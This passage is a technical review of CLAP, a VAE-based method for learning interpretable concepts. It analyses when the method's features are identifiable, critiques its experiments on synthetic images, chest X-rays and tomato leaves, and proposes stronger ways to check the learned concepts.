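$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)}=-\tfrac12\left(z_1^2+2z_2^2\right)+\tfrac12\log 6$$

A patient with average heart size and lung density has a 71% probability of disease. If heart size is 2 or −2 instead, the probability is 25%. A weighted sum cannot be high in the middle and low on both sides. By symmetry, the best linear classifier ignores both features and predicts a 50% probability for every patient.

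The squared terms come from the unequal variances, so the variance condition guarantees that they appear for every core feature. Predicting several diseases does not avoid the problem, because separate linear predictors still imply linear log-odds between any two label vectors. A linear classifier can be close to optimal if the diseases also shift the averages a lot, which may be why it worked well in the experiments.

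If the variances were the same under every label, a linear classifier would be optimal, but the features would no longer be identifiable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that if the features are normal and only their means change with the label, the learned features could always be a linear mixture of the true ones. Within this model, a hospital using a linear classifier therefore cannot have guarantees of both identifiable features and optimal classification.

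The mismatch may harm the concepts as well as the accuracy. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on one solution being best for every part of the objective. With a linear classifier and noisy images, training may improve accuracy by distorting the features so that a weighted sum of them predicts the disease better. The large weights on prediction would make this more likely.

An additive classifier with squared terms would remove the conflict in the two-label case. Its score is

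$$s(z)=c+\sum_i\left(a_iz_i+b_iz_i^2\right)$$

A doctor could still see each feature's contribution, as a curve instead of a straight line. With several diseases, the model generally needs one such score for each label vector, because separate scores for each disease may not capture how the diseases occur together.

### Repairing the guarantee with more labels

The swirl exists because, with only two labels, we can compare healthy and sick patients to find which ellipse a patient is on, but not where on it. A third label that changed the variances in a different proportion would define a second family of ellipses. A point cannot move along both ellipses at once, so this swirl would no longer work.

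Khemakhem and colleagues give a general condition of this type. Their model, the identifiable VAE, has $n$ latent features that are independent given an observed variable, such as a class label. If each feature's distribution has $k$ parameters that change with the label, the condition requires $nk+1$ label values whose parameter changes form an invertible matrix. Normal features with changing means and variances have $k=2$, so they need $2n+1$ label values. If this condition and mild smoothness conditions hold, each learned feature depends on exactly one true feature.

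As stated, their condition does not cover CLAP. Style features do not change with the label, so each one adds rows of zeros to the matrix and makes it non-invertible. But the argument can be adapted, and the adapted version is short for normal features.

Take $m$ true core features and $2m+1$ label vectors. For each label vector $y$, compare the likelihood of an image under $y$ with its likelihood under a reference label vector 0. The style features cancel, which leaves

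$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid 0)}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\alpha_i(y)\,z_i+\beta_i(y)\,z_i^2\right)+\text{constant}$$

The learned features $\hat z$ must satisfy an equation of the same form with the same left-hand side. If the matrix of the $\alpha_i(y)$ and $\beta_i(y)$ is invertible, we can write every $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ as a linear combination of the $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_j^2$, plus a constant.

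Squaring the expression for $z_i$ would give products such as $\hat z_1\hat z_2$ if it involved two learned features, and a fourth power if it contained a square. The expression for $z_i^2$ has neither, so $z_i=a\hat z_j+c$ for a single $j$. The learned core features are therefore the true ones up to order, scale and a harmless shift. The argument does not rely on any assertion about Gaussian-preserving maps, and extra style features do not raise the number of labels required.

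This condition is hard to meet with one diagnosis but not with many. Three core features require 7 label vectors, and the four artificial labels in the MPI3D experiment occur in 11 combinations. The CLAP paper reports that concept learning became worse with only one of those labels, which has just two values. Ten core features would require 21 label vectors. The 14 diseases in the X-ray data allow up to 16,384, although many will be too rare to estimate a variance from. The parameters must also change differently enough across label vectors to make the matrix invertible.

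### Repairing it by restricting the decoder

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, restrict the decoder instead. They assume it is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the feature space into regions and acts on each one as an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, have this form. If the decoder is also continuous and one-to-one, and the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, the images alone determine the features and the decoder up to a single affine map.

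This rules out the swirl, and CLAP's covariance argument can then remove the remaining linear mixing among the core features. Two labels are enough in this case. Kivva and colleagues also have a version that fully separates the features under a condition close to CLAP's, but it requires every variance ratio to be distinct. Two style features would both have a ratio of 1, so the affine result is the one to use for CLAP.

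CLAP's decoder uses ReLU layers, so it nearly meets the restriction. But the restriction also applies to the process that created the images, and Kivva and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic for real-world problems. A large ReLU network can also approximate almost any continuous function, including a decoder that undoes the swirl. The theorem rules out mixed features that fit the data exactly as well as the true ones, but mixed features could fit so nearly as well that a finite set of X-rays would not distinguish them. Kivva and colleagues leave open how much data is needed.

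These repairs match the two options that Moran and Aragam describe in the January 2026 version of their review, which are to restrict the form of the model or to collect richer data from different environments. Diseases serve as the environments in CLAP.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, also use varied data but try to recover only the concepts, not the whole latent space. They treat a concept as a direction in that space. Their data consist of a base dataset and further datasets filtered by concept, such as images chosen because the object is dark red. They need $n+2$ datasets for $n$ one-dimensional concepts, however many other features the images have.

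The two-label example fits this description. Its sick patients are distributed as if we had filtered the healthy ones, with some error, for average heart size and average lung density. The example therefore has two concepts and two datasets, while the result of Rajendran and colleagues requires four datasets. Their approach suits a hospital that can collect X-rays by visible feature, but CLAP is meant for one that has only diagnoses.

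### Does CLAP need concept labels?

Sinha and colleagues object that CLAP is unidentifiable without concept labels, citing work by Locatello and colleagues on learning with few labels. Taken as a general rule, the objection is too strong, because class labels also provide information that images alone lack. Khemakhem and colleagues allow the observed variable to be a class label, even a noisy one.

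Leemann and colleagues also recover concepts from a trained encoder without any human labels, even if the concepts are normally distributed and correlated. They describe their conditions as strict. The encoder must already represent the concepts linearly, and small changes in different concepts must affect separate groups of pixels. X-rays may not meet the pixel condition, because the heart and lungs share a border, so a larger heart and a smaller lung may change some of the same pixels.

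A hospital with many diagnoses may be able to identify core features without concept labels if the diagnoses change the features in enough different ways. If it has only one yes-or-no diagnosis and does not restrict the decoder, CLAP's features are not identifiable.

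## Testing whether the learned features are the right concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts behind a chest X-ray, so the features that CLAP learns from X-rays can't be checked against them. *Provable Concept Learning for Interpretable Predictions Using Variational Autoencoders* therefore tests CLAP first on artificial images whose true factors are known, and then on images of chest X-rays and tomato leaves.

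### Synthetic images with known concepts

Taeb et al. used three public datasets. In each one, they picked a few of the recorded factors, computed yes-or-no labels from them, and gave CLAP only the images and labels. The chosen factors are the concepts CLAP should recover, and everything else counts as style.

| Dataset | Hidden concepts | Style factors include | One of the label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
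| MPI3D | Object colour, shape and size | Camera height, background colour | Yes if the object is a cone or a pyramid |
| Shapes3D | Object colour and scale | Floor and wall colour, object shape | Yes if scale and colour values are both at least 3 |
| SmallNORB | Object type and lighting | Camera elevation and angle | Yes if object type is at least 5 and lighting is below 3 |

On MPI3D, CLAP's linear classifier had an accuracy above 0.99 on the 40% of images set aside for testing. Taeb et al. judged by eye that the traversals matched the hidden concepts. For example, one feature changed the object's size and another changed its shape. These two features had the largest global weights, but for the image shown in the paper, most of the local contribution came from size.

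### What the MPI3D labels do to the assumptions

The four MPI3D labels follow these rules:

1. Yes if the object is small, is white, green, brown or olive, and is a cone, cube, cylinder or sphere.
2. Yes if the object is large and is green, red or blue.
3. Yes if it is a cone or a pyramid.
4. Yes if it is a cylinder, a hexagonal object or a pyramid.

Four yes-or-no labels could form 16 label vectors, but only 11 occur. Four are impossible because labels 1 and 2 cannot both be "yes", since no object is both small and large. The fifth missing vector has "yes" for labels 1, 3 and 4. It cannot occur because only a pyramid gets "yes" for both 3 and 4, and label 1 excludes pyramids.

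Among images with four "no" answers, small objects are red or blue and large ones are white, brown or olive. Colour therefore determines size within this group, but CLAP's model assumes that the two are independent given the labels. The same kind of dependence appears whenever labels 1 and 2 are both "no", which covers 38 of the 72 combinations of colour, shape and size. Within each of the remaining groups, size does not vary.

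The labels also depend on the concepts, whereas in the model the concepts depend on the labels. As in the "infiltration" example, this is a problem because the causes of a label become dependent within each label group, even though colour and size are independent across the whole dataset. The reversed order alone would be harmless, since we can write any joint distribution of labels and concepts in either order.

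CLAP separated the concepts even though this data does not fit the theorem's assumptions. That is encouraging for a hospital whose data will not fit them either, but it is not evidence for the theorem, which does not apply here. Something else must explain the separation, such as a general tendency of VAEs to separate factors that vary independently. The hospital can rely less on that tendency, since heart and lung changes often occur together.

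The high accuracy also implies that CLAP did not store each concept in exactly one feature. Suppose only one core feature carried information about shape. For a linear classifier, labels 3 and 4 would then each change from "no" to "yes" at a single point along that feature. Two such points divide a line into three segments, but the shapes need four:

| Shapes | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, sphere | No | No |
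| Cone | Yes | No |
| Cylinder, hexagonal | No | Yes |
| Pyramid | Yes | Yes |

If only one feature carried information about shape, the classifier would get at least one label wrong for at least one of the six shapes. That is one error in 24 answers, which limits accuracy to about 0.958. Since CLAP scored above 0.99, at least two features must carry information about shape. Using several features is a reasonable way to represent six shapes with no natural order, but a doctor who looked at one "shape" feature would see only part of what the classifier uses.

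### Competing methods and ablations

For comparison, Taeb et al. ran SENN on MPI3D, which explains each concept through prototypes, or example images that represent it. They found no clear pattern in any concept's prototypes, and style factors seemed to matter. Part of the contrast with their own method may come from how the concepts are displayed, because a traversal varies one concept and holds everything else fixed, while prototypes are separate images that differ in many ways at once.

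The other main competitor is CCVAE, which Tom Joy and colleagues introduced in 2021. This VAE keeps label information in a separate set of latent features and predicts the labels from those. It takes the same inputs as CLAP, but its training doesn't push it to separate the concepts behind a label.

The final version of the paper has no numerical score for how well each method recovered the concepts. An earlier version did, based on a 2018 measure by Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams. Let $p_{ij}$ be factor $j$'s share of everything that feature $i$ helps to predict, with $K$ factors in total. The feature's score is

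$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}$$

A feature's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps to predict all factors equally. The overall score is a weighted average over features. CLAP scored 0.47, CCVAE scored 0.02, and β-VAE, which uses no labels and has a stronger penalty than a standard VAE, scored 0.35.

CLAP scored highest, but 0.47 is far from the clean separation in the theorem. With three factors, a feature that drew three quarters of its importance from one factor and one quarter from another would score 0.49. It is also disappointing that β-VAE, which never saw a label, scored about three quarters as high as CLAP. However, the theorem allows style features to mix with each other, so a score that includes them could be low even if the core features were perfect.

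Taeb et al. also removed parts of CLAP to see what each one contributes. Without the sparsity penalty, the model used some features to draw the image and others to predict the label, which the penalty should prevent. This result and the earlier finding that the prediction VAE alone learned mixed features fit the paper's account of what the parts do.

In another test, CLAP received only label 1 and separated the concepts less well. Taeb et al. conclude that CLAP needs strong supervision and works best with several labels. Their theorem allows for success with only two label values, but the swirl in the previous section shows that two can be too few. Using one label also makes the violation of independence worse, because 56 of the 72 combinations now share the answer "no", and colour, shape and size are dependent among those 56. The experiment cannot show whether the weaker supervision or the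 greater dependence caused the poorer separation.

### Chest X-rays and tomato leaves

On chest X-rays, CLAP predicted 14 labels with an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE. CLAP had separate features for heart shape and lung shape, while in CCVAE's traversals the two changed together. Taeb et al. argue that CLAP gives clearer features than CCVAE at about the same accuracy.

An accuracy of 0.903 says little about whether either model detects disease, because most answers are "no". *ChestX-ray8* lists 112,120 images in the full 14-disease dataset, with 80,989 disease labels between them. A program that always answered "no disease" would have an accuracy of

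$$1-\frac{80{,}989}{112{,}120\times 14}\approx 0.948$$

This is higher than CLAP's score, but the comparison depends on which labels and test images the authors used. In the earlier version of the paper, the labels are 13 diseases plus "healthy or not". About 46% of the images show at least one disease, so always answering "healthy" is often wrong on that label. With these labels, the constant answer scores between 0.916 and 0.928, depending on which disease the authors left out.

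These figures are for the whole dataset, but the authors tested CLAP on a "pre-defined" part of it. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) gives counts for one split of the data, in which the test part has roughly a fifth of the cases of each disease, as a random fifth of the images would. On that test set, the constant answer would score about the same as above. If CLAP's test images contained more disease, the constant answer would score lower. With the 14 diseases alone, disease labels would have to be almost twice as common to bring its score down to 0.903. With the "healthy" label included, 15% to 35% more errors would be enough.

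A classifier trained on this data should normally at least match the constant answer. The most likely explanation is therefore that Taeb et al. used the "healthy" label and a test set with more disease, and that CLAP was slightly better than always saying "no disease". In any case, a hospital should ask for a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, so a constant answer gets 0.5 however rare the disease is. The standard network in *ChestX-ray8* had AUCs from 0.66 for pneumonia and infiltration to 0.87 for hernia.

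The low image resolution may also explain why CLAP found heart and lung shape but not finer signs. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* reports the average size of the boxes that mark diseases on the original images. Scaled to CLAP's 64×64 pixels, the box for an enlarged heart would cover about 27×27 pixels, but the one for atelectasis only about 11×11. Shrinking the images could therefore erase small or faint signs before training starts.

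On photographs of tomato leaves from the PlantVillage dataset, with nine diseases and a "healthy" label, CLAP scored 0.972 and CCVAE 0.979. Each leaf belongs to one of the ten classes, so answering "no" to everything would score 0.9. Both models beat that, so they clearly learned to recognise diseases. The authors again found CLAP's features distinct and meaningful and CCVAE's mixed. If they are right, CLAP's features were clearer and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

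### The trouble with judging by eye

Taeb et al. chose the training settings by looking at traversals and then used traversals as the main evidence that the concepts are separate. This makes the evidence weaker than it looks. If someone trains several models and keeps the one with the cleanest traversals, those traversals will look clean whether or not the method tends to produce such models. On X-rays, people may also prefer the model that shows what they expect, such as a heart and two lungs.

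Taeb and colleagues reply that they looked only at training images, and that an expert inspects the features as part of the procedure anyway. Using only training images rules out tuning on the test images, but it doesn't address the selection of models that look good. Including an expert seems fair as a description of how a hospital would use CLAP, but it means the experiments evaluate CLAP together with the person who picks the model, and another hospital's expert might pick a different one. Locatello and colleagues concluded from their large 2019 study that people seemingly cannot identify well-disentangled models without some labels for the true factors.

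Taeb and colleagues also acknowledge that the decoded images are blurred, which makes fine details hard to name, and that small datasets remain a challenge. On their workshop poster, they list using generative adversarial networks to sharpen the images and combining data from several sources as work in progress. A sharper decoder could help the doctor, but it could also add convincing detail that the feature does not control.

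The paper does not test whether CLAP's explanations help doctors make better decisions. A doctor might understand a traversal perfectly and still trust the classifier when it is wrong.

### A stronger test

I would start with synthetic data and score each concept. The Eastwood and Williams measure shows whether a feature mixes factors. The definition of alignment in GlanceNets also requires the feature to increase or decrease monotonically with its factor, which a rank correlation can check. These scores would also detect the swirl from the previous section, which leaves accuracy unchanged. One set of synthetic labels should satisfy CLAP's assumptions and another should violate them by a known amount, to show whether the theorem predicts when CLAP succeeds.

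Repeating the training with different random seeds is especially useful because it also works on X-rays. If the features are identifiable and training succeeds, each feature in one run should be a rescaled copy of exactly one feature in every other run. The hospital can check this without concept labels by correlating the features across runs. If the features don't match, at least one run has not found the true concepts. A match is weaker evidence, since every run could learn the same wrong features. The hospital should report all the runs, including those whose traversals look bad.

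Leakage checks would test whether a feature contains information beyond the concept it is named after. On MPI3D, one could take only the small objects and try to predict their colour from the "size" feature. Size and colour are independent in the full dataset, so any accuracy above chance would be leakage. On X-rays, one could similarly try to predict the scanner type from the core features among patients with the same diseases.

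A blind naming task would replace the authors' own reading of the traversals. Radiologists would see traversals from CLAP, CCVAE and the prediction VAE alone, in random order and without the method's name, and write down what changes. Some features should be deliberately mixed, to test whether radiologists confidently name those too. The radiologists would then say which of two new X-rays has the higher value of the feature they named, repeating this for many pairs. If they do no better than chance, the name is wrong or useless, even if everyone agreed on it.

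### Replacing names chosen by eye with a few labels

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, match learned features to named concepts with a small set of concept labels. Their method starts from features that some other model has already learned. An expert records the value of each concept for $n$ images, and the method then predicts each concept $C_i$ from all the features $M_j$:

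$$\hat\beta_i=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\Big\|C_i-\sum_{j}\varphi(M_j)\,\beta^j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sqrt{p}\sum_j\|\beta^j\|$$

Here $\varphi$ turns each feature into $p$ numbers, for example its value and its square, which allows for curved relations. The penalty tends to set the coefficients $\beta^j$ of an irrelevant feature to zero together. The length of $\hat\beta_i^j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is linked to concept $i$, and the method picks the one-to-one matching with the largest total length.

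They prove that with $d$ features the matching is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of labelled images satisfies

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the concept labels, $E$ is just under half the length of the smallest true coefficient vector, and $c$ depends on how correlated the features are. The number of features matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. With $p=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from 10 features to 20 raises the requirement by about 12%.

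The assumptions are strict. Each learned feature must already correspond to exactly one concept, and the correlation between any two features must stay below 1/14 (about 0.07). Heart size and lung density could easily be more correlated than that among a hospital's patients. The bound is also conservative. For ten features with correlations up to 0.036 and noise a tenth the size of the coefficient, it requires about 2,500 labelled images.

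In the paper's experiments, far fewer were often enough, even with correlations that may have exceeded the limit. The table gives the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong feature, averaged over 50 random seeds. The last column is $R^2$, the share of a concept's variance that its matched feature explains.

| Features from | Data | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | $R^2$ with 10,000 labels |
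|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | Synthetic time series | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Identifiable VAE | Synthetic time series | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| CITRIS-VAE | Rendered 3D objects | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Identifiable VAE | Rendered 3D objects | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

On both image rows, 100 labels were enough for a nearly perfect matching. But a correctly matched feature can still be a poor copy of its concept. On the time series, the identifiable VAE's features had no matching errors at 10,000 labels, yet explained only 28% of the variance. Replacing the linear fit with a neural network raised this only to 31%, so the features themselves were poor. On the rendered objects, the network explained much more variance than the linear fit, 65% for CITRIS-VAE and 74% for the identifiable VAE, which suggests that much of the shortfall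 there came from nonlinear relations.

Fokkema and colleagues did not test CLAP, but a hospital could use their method to check a name that a radiologist has proposed for a feature. For example, a radiologist could measure heart size on 100 X-rays using a standard ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. The hospital could then test whether the "heart shape" feature predicts this ratio and the other features add nothing to the prediction. This takes much less work than labelling every training image, but it only works for concepts that someone can already measure. If CLAP found a sign of disease new to medicine, radiologists would first have to agree on how to score it.
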